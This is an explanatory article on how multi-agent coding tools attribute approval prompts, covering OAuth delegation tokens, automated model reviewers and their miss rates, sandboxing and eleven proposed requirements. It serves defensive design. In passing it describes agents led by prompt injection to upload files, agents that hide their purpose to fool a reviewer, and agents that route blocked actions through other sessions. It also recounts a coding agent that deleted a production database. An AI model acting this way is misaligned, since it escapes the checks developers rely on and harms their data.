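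A refusal can also apply across agents. Anthropic says that a teammate can't get around a refusal by passing the action to another teammate. For separate sessions, it says Claude is instructed not to ask another session to do what its own session has blocked. That instruction is weaker than a check in the harness because the model could disregard it. If the other session already had a lasting grant for the command and no classifier was running, no approval prompt would stop the model.

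Attribution also gets less exact when a message leaves a session. If a subagent writes to another session, the message arrives under the sending session's name, and only the text identifies the subagent. A reply goes to the sending session's main conversation, so a subagent may never receive a question about a claim it made.

### Plans that nobody reviews

Claude Code makes one exception for teammates. If the lead agent is in plan mode when it starts a teammate, the teammate can only read until it has written a plan. It then sends the plan to the lead for approval, but Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without prompting the person or having the lead review it.

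The teammate's edits and commands still go through the normal permission prompts, so the automatic approval doesn't let it change anything unchecked. But the developer loses the chance to see the whole plan before the prompts for single steps begin. This probably matters, since users reject plans far more often than single actions.

Calling such a plan "approved" is misleading. A developer who later sees the word in a transcript could easily believe that the lead, or even a colleague, had read the plan and agreed to it.

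### A model as the approver

Codex separates when an action needs approval from who gives it. OpenAI's *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI* introduced a setting that sends approval requests either to the user or to a reviewing subagent. Requests from other subagents go to the same reviewer.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes automatic review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, and the reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise have needed a person's approval. It sees a shortened transcript and the exact action, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning, and returns a decision with a reason. Codex interrupts the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn.

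Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

In artificial tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far on its own and 99.3% of those caused by three kinds of prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which testers could mislead the reviewer, and they warn that it doesn't guarantee security. An agent that conceals its purpose might write a request that looks harmless, or stay inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

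The person can overrule a refusal by using the `/approve` command, which lists recent refusals, and selecting one action for a single retry. This approval covers only that exact action in the same context, which makes it about the narrowest grant in any of these tools. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse again if its policy doesn't allow the person to override that kind of refusal.

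A record has to distinguish a person's approval from a model's. Codex's reviewer, which is a model, may approve a risky action if the user has clearly asked for it. Suppose it approves an upload by `deployer`, and a later summary records this as "the user approved uploads to `files.example.com`". At the next review, the reviewer could then mistake the earlier model's judgment for the user's wish and approve something the user never considered.

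The distinction also matters after a mistake, because people and models fail in different ways. A tired developer needs fewer or better prompts, while a faulty model reviewer needs a new policy or a better model. A person's name on an approval doesn't prove that they checked carefully, as Anthropic's paid testers showed.

### Delegation written into a credential

The developer can learn from prompts and messages who is asking. The service that carries out the action also needs to identify the requester, but it usually receives only an account or a key. Delegation credentials give it more information.

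OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act on someone's account without their password. The program presents a token that the service can check. The token contains statements called claims, and a 2020 extension, RFC 8693 (*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*), defines an actor claim, `act`, that identifies the party acting on someone else's behalf. One actor claim can contain another, so a token can record a chain of delegation.

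`scp` normally logs in with a key and doesn't use these tokens. If `files.example.com` accepted uploads through a web service instead, the claims for an upload by `docs-researcher` might include:

```
{
  "sub": "developer",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com",
  "scope": "upload",
  "act": {
    "sub": "docs-researcher",
    "act": { "sub": "main" }
  }
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the person whose authority the token uses. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it. Under the standard, the service should base its decision on the top-level claims and the current actor, and treat any earlier actors as informational only. The server could therefore refuse `docs-researcher` and accept `deployer`, which it can't do when both use the developer's key.

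*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) builds on OAuth in a similar way. It proposes one token that identifies the user, another that identifies the agent, and a third in which the user delegates authority to the agent within stated limits.

Other designs in Zhou and Zhang's survey are narrower. Some use tokens that each holder can restrict further but never widen, which would solve the problem of `deployer`'s helpers. In another, called SUDP, a separate custodian holds the credential, so the agent never does. The custodian checks that the user approved a precisely described operation and carries out only that operation.

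A valid token proves that its issuer gave the named agent certain authority on behalf of the named user. If the token includes the chain, it also shows how the authority reached the agent, as far as the issuer knew. It doesn't show what `docs-researcher` has been reading or whether the developer wants this archive on that server. An agent following a stranger's instructions presents the same token, so the confused deputy problem remains. The names are only as reliable as the harness or other issuer that supplied them.

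The developer never sees the token, which the service checks after the developer has answered the prompt. A harness could read the token beforehand and show on the prompt whose account the action will use, but none of the tools compared earlier is documented as doing this.

### An agent with its own account

A chain that begins with "the developer" assumes that a single developer is directing the agent. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that works in a shared Slack channel, where three engineers and a product manager might all give it instructions. The agent may also act on a schedule, long after the person who asked has logged off. Anthropic concludes that no single person's permissions would always be the right ones.

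In a channel, Claude therefore uses its own accounts. It posts as the Claude app, proposes code changes as the Claude GitHub App, and queries databases through an account an administrator set up. Permissions belong to the channel. Each private channel has a separate identity, and public channels share one. In direct messages, Claude uses the individual's own accounts.

This keeps personal documents out of shared channels, because no member's credentials are involved. It also makes access easier to withdraw, since revoking the identity ends its access everywhere. But someone who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's profile allows that. This fits the formal definition of a confused deputy given earlier, except that here an administrator has chosen the arrangement. Anthropic suggests setting a channel's permissions to suit its least-privileged member. It plans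 to add a check that the person asking also has permission.

Because Claude has a separate account, GitHub's log shows when Claude, rather than an engineer, made a change, but it doesn't show which engineer asked for it. Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields in its exported usage data to identify who tagged Claude in a channel. Anthropic plans to let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access, and in a channel of four people the record will also need to show who gave the approval.

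### What an approval record should contain

Codex and Claude Code already log part of this. Since March 2026, Codex has recorded whether a tool approval came from the user, the configuration or the automated reviewer (OpenAI, *codex-otel*, 2026). When OpenAI first added the reviewer, it left saving the reviewer's decisions in the thread history for later work.

For file edits, Claude Code distinguishes decisions made by configuration, by a hook and by the user, and it separates permanent answers from temporary ones. Its optional traces nest a subagent's activity under the call that started it. But in exported records of requests to the model, it replaces the names of user-defined subagents with `custom` unless an administrator turns on more detail, so `docs-researcher`, `test-runner` and `deployer` would all have the same name.

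The hardest case for a record is a call that ran without a prompt because of an earlier answer to another agent. For the `npm test` example, an adequate entry might look like this (the times and request number are invented):

```
Call         15:10, npm test
Requester    docs-researcher, started 14:02 by main
Decided by   saved rule "npm test *"
Rule from    request 17, made by test-runner at 14:31
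Answered by  the developer, at the terminal
Scope        all agents, this repository, no end date
Shown        copy of the prompt for request 17
Account      the developer's account on the laptop
```

Without the fourth line, a reader would learn that a rule allowed the call but not that the developer had a different agent in mind. The copy of the prompt matters because a later version of the harness may word the same choice differently.

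The "Decided by" field needs at least five possible values: a person, a rule, a hook, a model, and nobody, which is for teammates' plans. If a model decided, the entry should include the model's version and its stated reason. If one agent passed on a claim that the developer had agreed, the entry should attribute the claim to that agent. An outsider would also need some way to verify the entry, such as a signature, which none of the ten runtimes in Kodathala and colleagues' audit provides.

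## Requirements for attributing approval prompts

The eleven requirements below are a proposal for any harness in which several agents ask one person for approval. No company or standards body has adopted them as a set. Each one has a pass-or-fail test for products.

### The eleven requirements

1. The harness supplies the requester's identity, because a model can write any name. This costs almost nothing within one program, since the harness already knows which agent made the call. If a separate editor draws the prompt, the protocol between them needs a field for the requester, which benbrandt's draft for the Agent Client Protocol lacks.

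2. The label shows the requester's type, the particular running copy and the lineage, because the risk depends on the agent's job, what it has read and who gave it the work. The cost is space. Even `Atlas [docs-researcher], for main` takes 33 characters, and a deeply nested agent needs more.

3. Every prompt has a label, in a region that agents can't write to, because people take a name from wherever they see it. This costs a few reserved lines in a terminal, or a separate account and channel in a chat program.

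4. The prompt marks all text that an agent wrote, because people who trust the frame may trust everything inside it. The cost is that honest explanations carry less weight too. Claude Code already protects its main model in a similar way. According to Anthropic, it inserts a backslash into any part of a subagent's report that imitates Claude Code's own output.

5. The prompt shows the exact action, because a trusted agent can propose a harmful command. The cost is time. When Hossain and colleagues added the exact details to a short description, unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 43.3%, but the median decision took 23.4 seconds instead of 16.3.

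6. The person can open the requester's conversation before answering, because a name doesn't show what the agent has read. This takes one key on the prompt, plus the person's time if they read the conversation.

7. An answer applies to one request and works once, because prompts can change, overlap or stay on the screen too long. The computing cost is negligible. The gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues took 3.5 milliseconds to process a request and 3.4 to verify the signed approval. In five of the runtimes they audited, a used approval became valid again if the run went back to an earlier state.

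8. A new prompt ignores answer keys for about half a second, because people need time to react to it. Most people will spend that time reading anyway.

9. A lasting grant covers only the requester unless the person widens it, because the person judged that agent's request. Zhou and Zhang similarly recommend reusing an approval within its scope and presenting any expansion as a separate request. The cost is more prompts.

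10. If the harness can't identify the requester, the prompt says "unknown agent", because people may otherwise assume that the request comes from the agent on the screen. If this happens often, they will stop noticing it.

11. The record names the requester and whoever approved the action, because otherwise nobody can trace the action back to a person's decision. Surapani and colleagues call this problem the attribution gap. They cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. A fuller record takes up storage and may contain secrets. It should also outlast the transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default.

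Even a narrow lasting grant makes a careless approval more harmful. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, one type of attack succeeded 30% of the time against a person who sometimes approved without reading. When the prompt also offered a lasting grant, the rate rose to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later requests.

The table gives the tests and the closest shipped tool for each. "Partly" means that the tool does some of what the requirement asks.

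| Requirement | Test | Closest shipped tool |
|---|---|---|
| Identity from the harness | An agent calls itself `deployer` in everything it writes. Its label stays the same. | Codex passes, judging by its February 2026 code |
| Type, copy and lineage | Two copies of `test-runner` and a helper of each ask at once. All four labels differ, and each helper's label shows which copy it works for. | Codex, partly: type and copy, but no lineage |
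| Label in a protected region | An agent prints a copy of a prompt. The copy stays in the area for agents' text, and every real prompt has a label. | None documented; Codex omits the label for the thread on the screen |
| Agent's text marked | The tester changes only the agent's explanation. Nothing outside the marked area changes. | Codex, partly: it names the tool server behind a question |
| Exact action | Two commands differ by one character, which may be invisible. Their prompts differ, and the person can read both commands in full. | OpenClaw, partly: it reveals invisible characters but limits the length |
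| Conversation open to inspection | The tester opens the requester's conversation from the prompt and returns. The request is still waiting. | Codex passes, according to its documentation |
| One answer for one request | The tester approves a command and then changes it, and also submits a used approval again. Neither action runs. | Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit passes |
| No stray keys | The tester presses each answer key 0.1 seconds after a prompt appears or replaces another. The request is still waiting. | None documented for agents, though browsers have such a delay |
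| Narrow grants | `test-runner` gets a lasting grant for `npm test`. `docs-researcher` still has to ask. | None documented; Claude Code applies the answer to the whole session |
| Unknown requester | The tester removes the requester's name and type. The prompt says "unknown agent". | Codex, partly: it shows `Agent` and part of an identifier |
| Requester and approver recorded | The tester picks a call that a saved rule allowed. The log names the agent, the person who created the rule and the agent they were answering. | Codex and Claude Code, partly: they log whether a person, a setting or an automated check decided |

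Microsoft's toolkit is for developers who build their own agents. Kodathala and colleagues found it the strongest of the outside designs they tested. It rejected actions that had changed after approval, and it accepted each approval only once.

### The full prompt in a terminal

For the website example, a prompt that follows these requirements might look like this (the nickname, times, request number and explanation are invented):

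```
REQUEST 23                                     1 more waiting

FROM THE HARNESS
  Requester   Atlas [docs-researcher]
              started by main at 14:02
  Command     scp out.tar.gz files.example.com:/incoming/
  Effect      sends out.tar.gz to files.example.com
  Has read    4 web pages, task message from main
  Login key   unknown until scp starts

CLAIMED BY ATLAS, NOT CHECKED
  | The hosting guide gives this address for uploads.

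  [o] open Atlas's conversation      [n] refuse
  [a] allow Atlas to do this once    [m] more choices
```

The fields under "From the harness" are verified, except the login key, which is marked as unknown. The harness took the verified fields from its own records or worked them out from the waiting command. The explanation at the bottom is only a claim. The prompt doesn't use the word "verified" because a hurried reader could take it to mean the upload is safe. The harness's records show that Atlas opened four web pages, but not whether those pages contained hostile instructions.

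The explanation is open here to show how the prompt marks it. It would normally start closed, since some people may believe the explanation instead of checking the command.

The "Has read" line appears on every full prompt, even when the agent has read nothing from outside, so that users don't take a missing line to mean the agent is harmless. "More choices" leads to the lasting grants, listed from narrowest to widest scope: this agent only, every `docs-researcher`, or all agents in the session.

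If the harness can't determine what a command will do, it should mark the effect as unknown in the effect line. Even a correct effect line doesn't describe the archive's contents. A harness that tracks files could add a line such as `Built from  dist/, customers.csv`, and the presence of `customers.csv` would be a good reason to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues tested a screen that quotes the user's original restriction, describes what the action would do in light of earlier steps, and links that description to the evidence. People approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with this screen and 32.5% with a plain log of the same facts. The study was small, and after adjustment the difference could still have been zero. In a separate test, the monitor behind the screen detected 89.2% of violations, so the absence of a warning wouldn't prove that a file is safe to send.

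### The same request as a chat message

In a chat channel, the developer may be away from the project and unable to see what the agents were doing. The message therefore has to include some context that a terminal already provides:

```
Approvals                                              14:46

Atlas [docs-researcher] asks to run a command
Started by main at 14:02
Session: website, on the developer's laptop

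    scp out.tar.gz files.example.com:/incoming/

Everything above, and "has read 4 web pages", comes from the harness. It is not known which login key scp will use. Atlas claims that "The hosting guide gives this address for uploads", but this has not been checked.

[Refuse]   [Allow Atlas once]   [Open Atlas's conversation]

Request 23. Only the developer can answer. Expires at 15:01.
```

The session name matters because several harnesses may use the same channel, each with its own `docs-researcher`. The last line shows who may answer, so that a colleague's click doesn't count. It also includes a time limit, because a chat message can go unread for hours.

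The name "Approvals" at the top of a prompt doesn't prove who sent it, because another account might be able to use the same name. The third requirement is therefore a separate account and channel.

The chat version offers no lasting grants, because someone reading it on a phone would struggle to judge what four agents should be allowed to do for the rest of the day. After the developer answers, the harness should replace the buttons with the result, such as "Refused by the developer at 14:47".

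### A short version for low-risk requests

Few people will read a dozen lines carefully each time an agent wants to create a folder. Hossain and colleagues' participants also reported a higher workload with more detailed screens, averaging 27.3 with the basic prompt and 43.0 with the most effective one (out of 100). A low-risk request could fit on one line:

```
Rowan [test-runner]: mkdir reports   [a] once  [n] no  [d] details
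```

This version keeps the requester and the exact command, and the `d` key opens the full prompt. It omits the main agent, which started Rowan, but a line for a helper would still show the helper's parent. The delay, the single-use answer and the record work as before.

The harness should choose the length by fixed rules, because an agent that could choose it might get less scrutiny for a risky request. A request could qualify for the short version if all of these are true:

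- The sandbox keeps the action inside the project and off the network.
- The person can easily undo the action.
- The harness has identified the requester.
- Neither the requester nor any agent above it has read text from outside the project.
- The whole command fits on the line.

The rules shouldn't depend on the harness fully analyzing the command. Weng's prototype couldn't analyze 87% of ordinary example commands, so a harness that required full analysis before using the short version would rarely use it. A sandbox can limit a command's effects without analyzing the command.

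Hossain and colleagues' median times give an estimate of the possible saving. At 33.2 seconds each, 100 full prompts would take 3,320 seconds. If 90 of them were short and took 23.4 seconds each, like the study's prompt that showed only the exact action, the total would be 2,438 seconds, about a quarter less. A developer would probably answer routine requests much faster than either median. The risk is that a dangerous request gets the short version by mistake.

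### A separate pane for each agent

If every agent has its own pane, the person can tell which agent is asking by where the prompt appears. The conversation that led to the request is just above it, so there is less need for a label or a key that opens the conversation. This layout works particularly well for a few long-running agents. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes Claude Code's agent view, which applies a similar idea to separate sessions.

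The main limit on using panes is space, since a large monitor can fit five but not 20. Subagents in Claude Code don't get their own panes. According to Anthropic, split panes for teams don't work in some common terminals, including Windows Terminal and the one built into VS Code.

Panes make some requirements more important. The protected region still matters because each prompt appears beside text from its own agent. A key press goes to the active pane, which may not be the one the person is looking at.

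### Confirmation on a second device

A phone is useful if an attacker may control the computer where the agents run. The agents can't press the phone's buttons, and the phone can sign an approval that an outsider can later verify. A developer typing in the terminal also can't accidentally approve a request on the phone.

Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the phone, but their experiments left out the tampering with the computer's display that a phone is meant to guard against.

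Showing an approval prompt on a phone doesn't make the requester's name more accurate. If a compromised harness falsely reports that `deployer` made the request, the phone will show that name above an otherwise accurate command. The developer may also find the agent's conversation harder to read on a small screen.

### A parent that answers for its children

A parent agent wrote its child's task, so it may judge the child's requests better than a person who has never seen that task. It can also answer immediately. In the strongest version of having the parent answer requests, it can approve only what the person has already allowed it to do, and it passes all other requests to the person. The person then receives fewer requests, all from an agent they know.

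The parent isn't an independent check, however. It may have read the same hostile page as the child, or written a bad task. Its training also rewards completing tasks. Trębacz and colleagues warn that this creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle, which is why Codex uses a separate reviewing agent.

The parent also needs each message correctly labeled with its sender, because one child could send a message in another's name. The record should name the parent as the approver, so that nobody mistakes its answer for the developer's.

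### An automated reviewer

Among these approaches, automated review has the strongest direct evidence. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, the automated reviewer blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The reviewer's block rate also stayed steady as sessions got longer. Trębacz and colleagues report that automatic review makes Codex sessions stop for a person's approval about 200 times less often.

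A reviewing model also needs to identify which agent made a request. Anthropic explains that inside a subagent, the parent agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task looks as if the user had authorized it. Claude Code's reviewer therefore checks the task when the parent delegates it and the subagent's actions again when the subagent returns its results. Claude Code also withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer, because they might persuade it to approve something harmful.

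An earlier version of this reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A reliable record of who approved what, and for which agent, might prevent some of these mistakes.

Claude Code still prompts the person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

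### Sandboxing

A sandbox can make many approval prompts unnecessary. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits even when the developer is tired or away, and the requester's name doesn't matter for an action that can't do serious harm. In the website example, a sandbox without network access would stop `docs-researcher` from uploading the archive.

The sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out private files such as login keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox.

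A sandbox can't remove every prompt, because some tasks need access beyond its limits. For example, `deployer` needs the network to publish the website. Each lasting exception makes the sandbox less restrictive, and Wang and colleagues found no principled way in current products to tighten it again. They link a July 2025 incident, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a development task, to a sandbox that allowed too much.

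### What each approach leaves to the prompt

| Approach | Requirements it makes unnecessary | Requirements that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate panes | The requester's type and copy on the label, the "unknown agent" label, and a key to open the conversation | Identity from the harness, lineage, the protected region, and all the requirements for the action, the answer, grants and the record |
| Second device | A protected region in the terminal, and the delay for keys typed there | Identity from the harness, the full label, marked text, access to the conversation, narrow grants and the record |
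| Parent answers | The screen region, the delay and the key to open the conversation, for requests the parent handles | Identity from the harness, marked text, the exact action, single-use answers, narrow grants and the record; all eleven for requests it passes on |
| Automated reviewer | The screen region, the delay and the key to open the conversation, for requests it handles | Identity from the harness, lineage, marked text, the exact action, single-use answers, narrow grants and the record; all eleven when it asks the person |
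| Sandboxing | All except a record of the requester, for actions inside the sandbox | All eleven for actions that need wider access |

A second device still needs single-use answers and the exact action, though the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built provides both.

Sandboxing and automated review work well together. In Trębacz and colleagues' example of 10,000 actions, only three requests reached the user. If a careful decision took 33.2 seconds, as with Hossain and colleagues' best screen, the user would spend about 100 seconds on those three. Without the reviewer, the user would spend more than six and a half hours on the 720 requests to go beyond the sandbox.

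With so few requests, the harness can show the full prompt every time. It should also include the reviewer's reason for refusing, marked as a model's opinion, because the person now has to decide whether to overrule the refusal.
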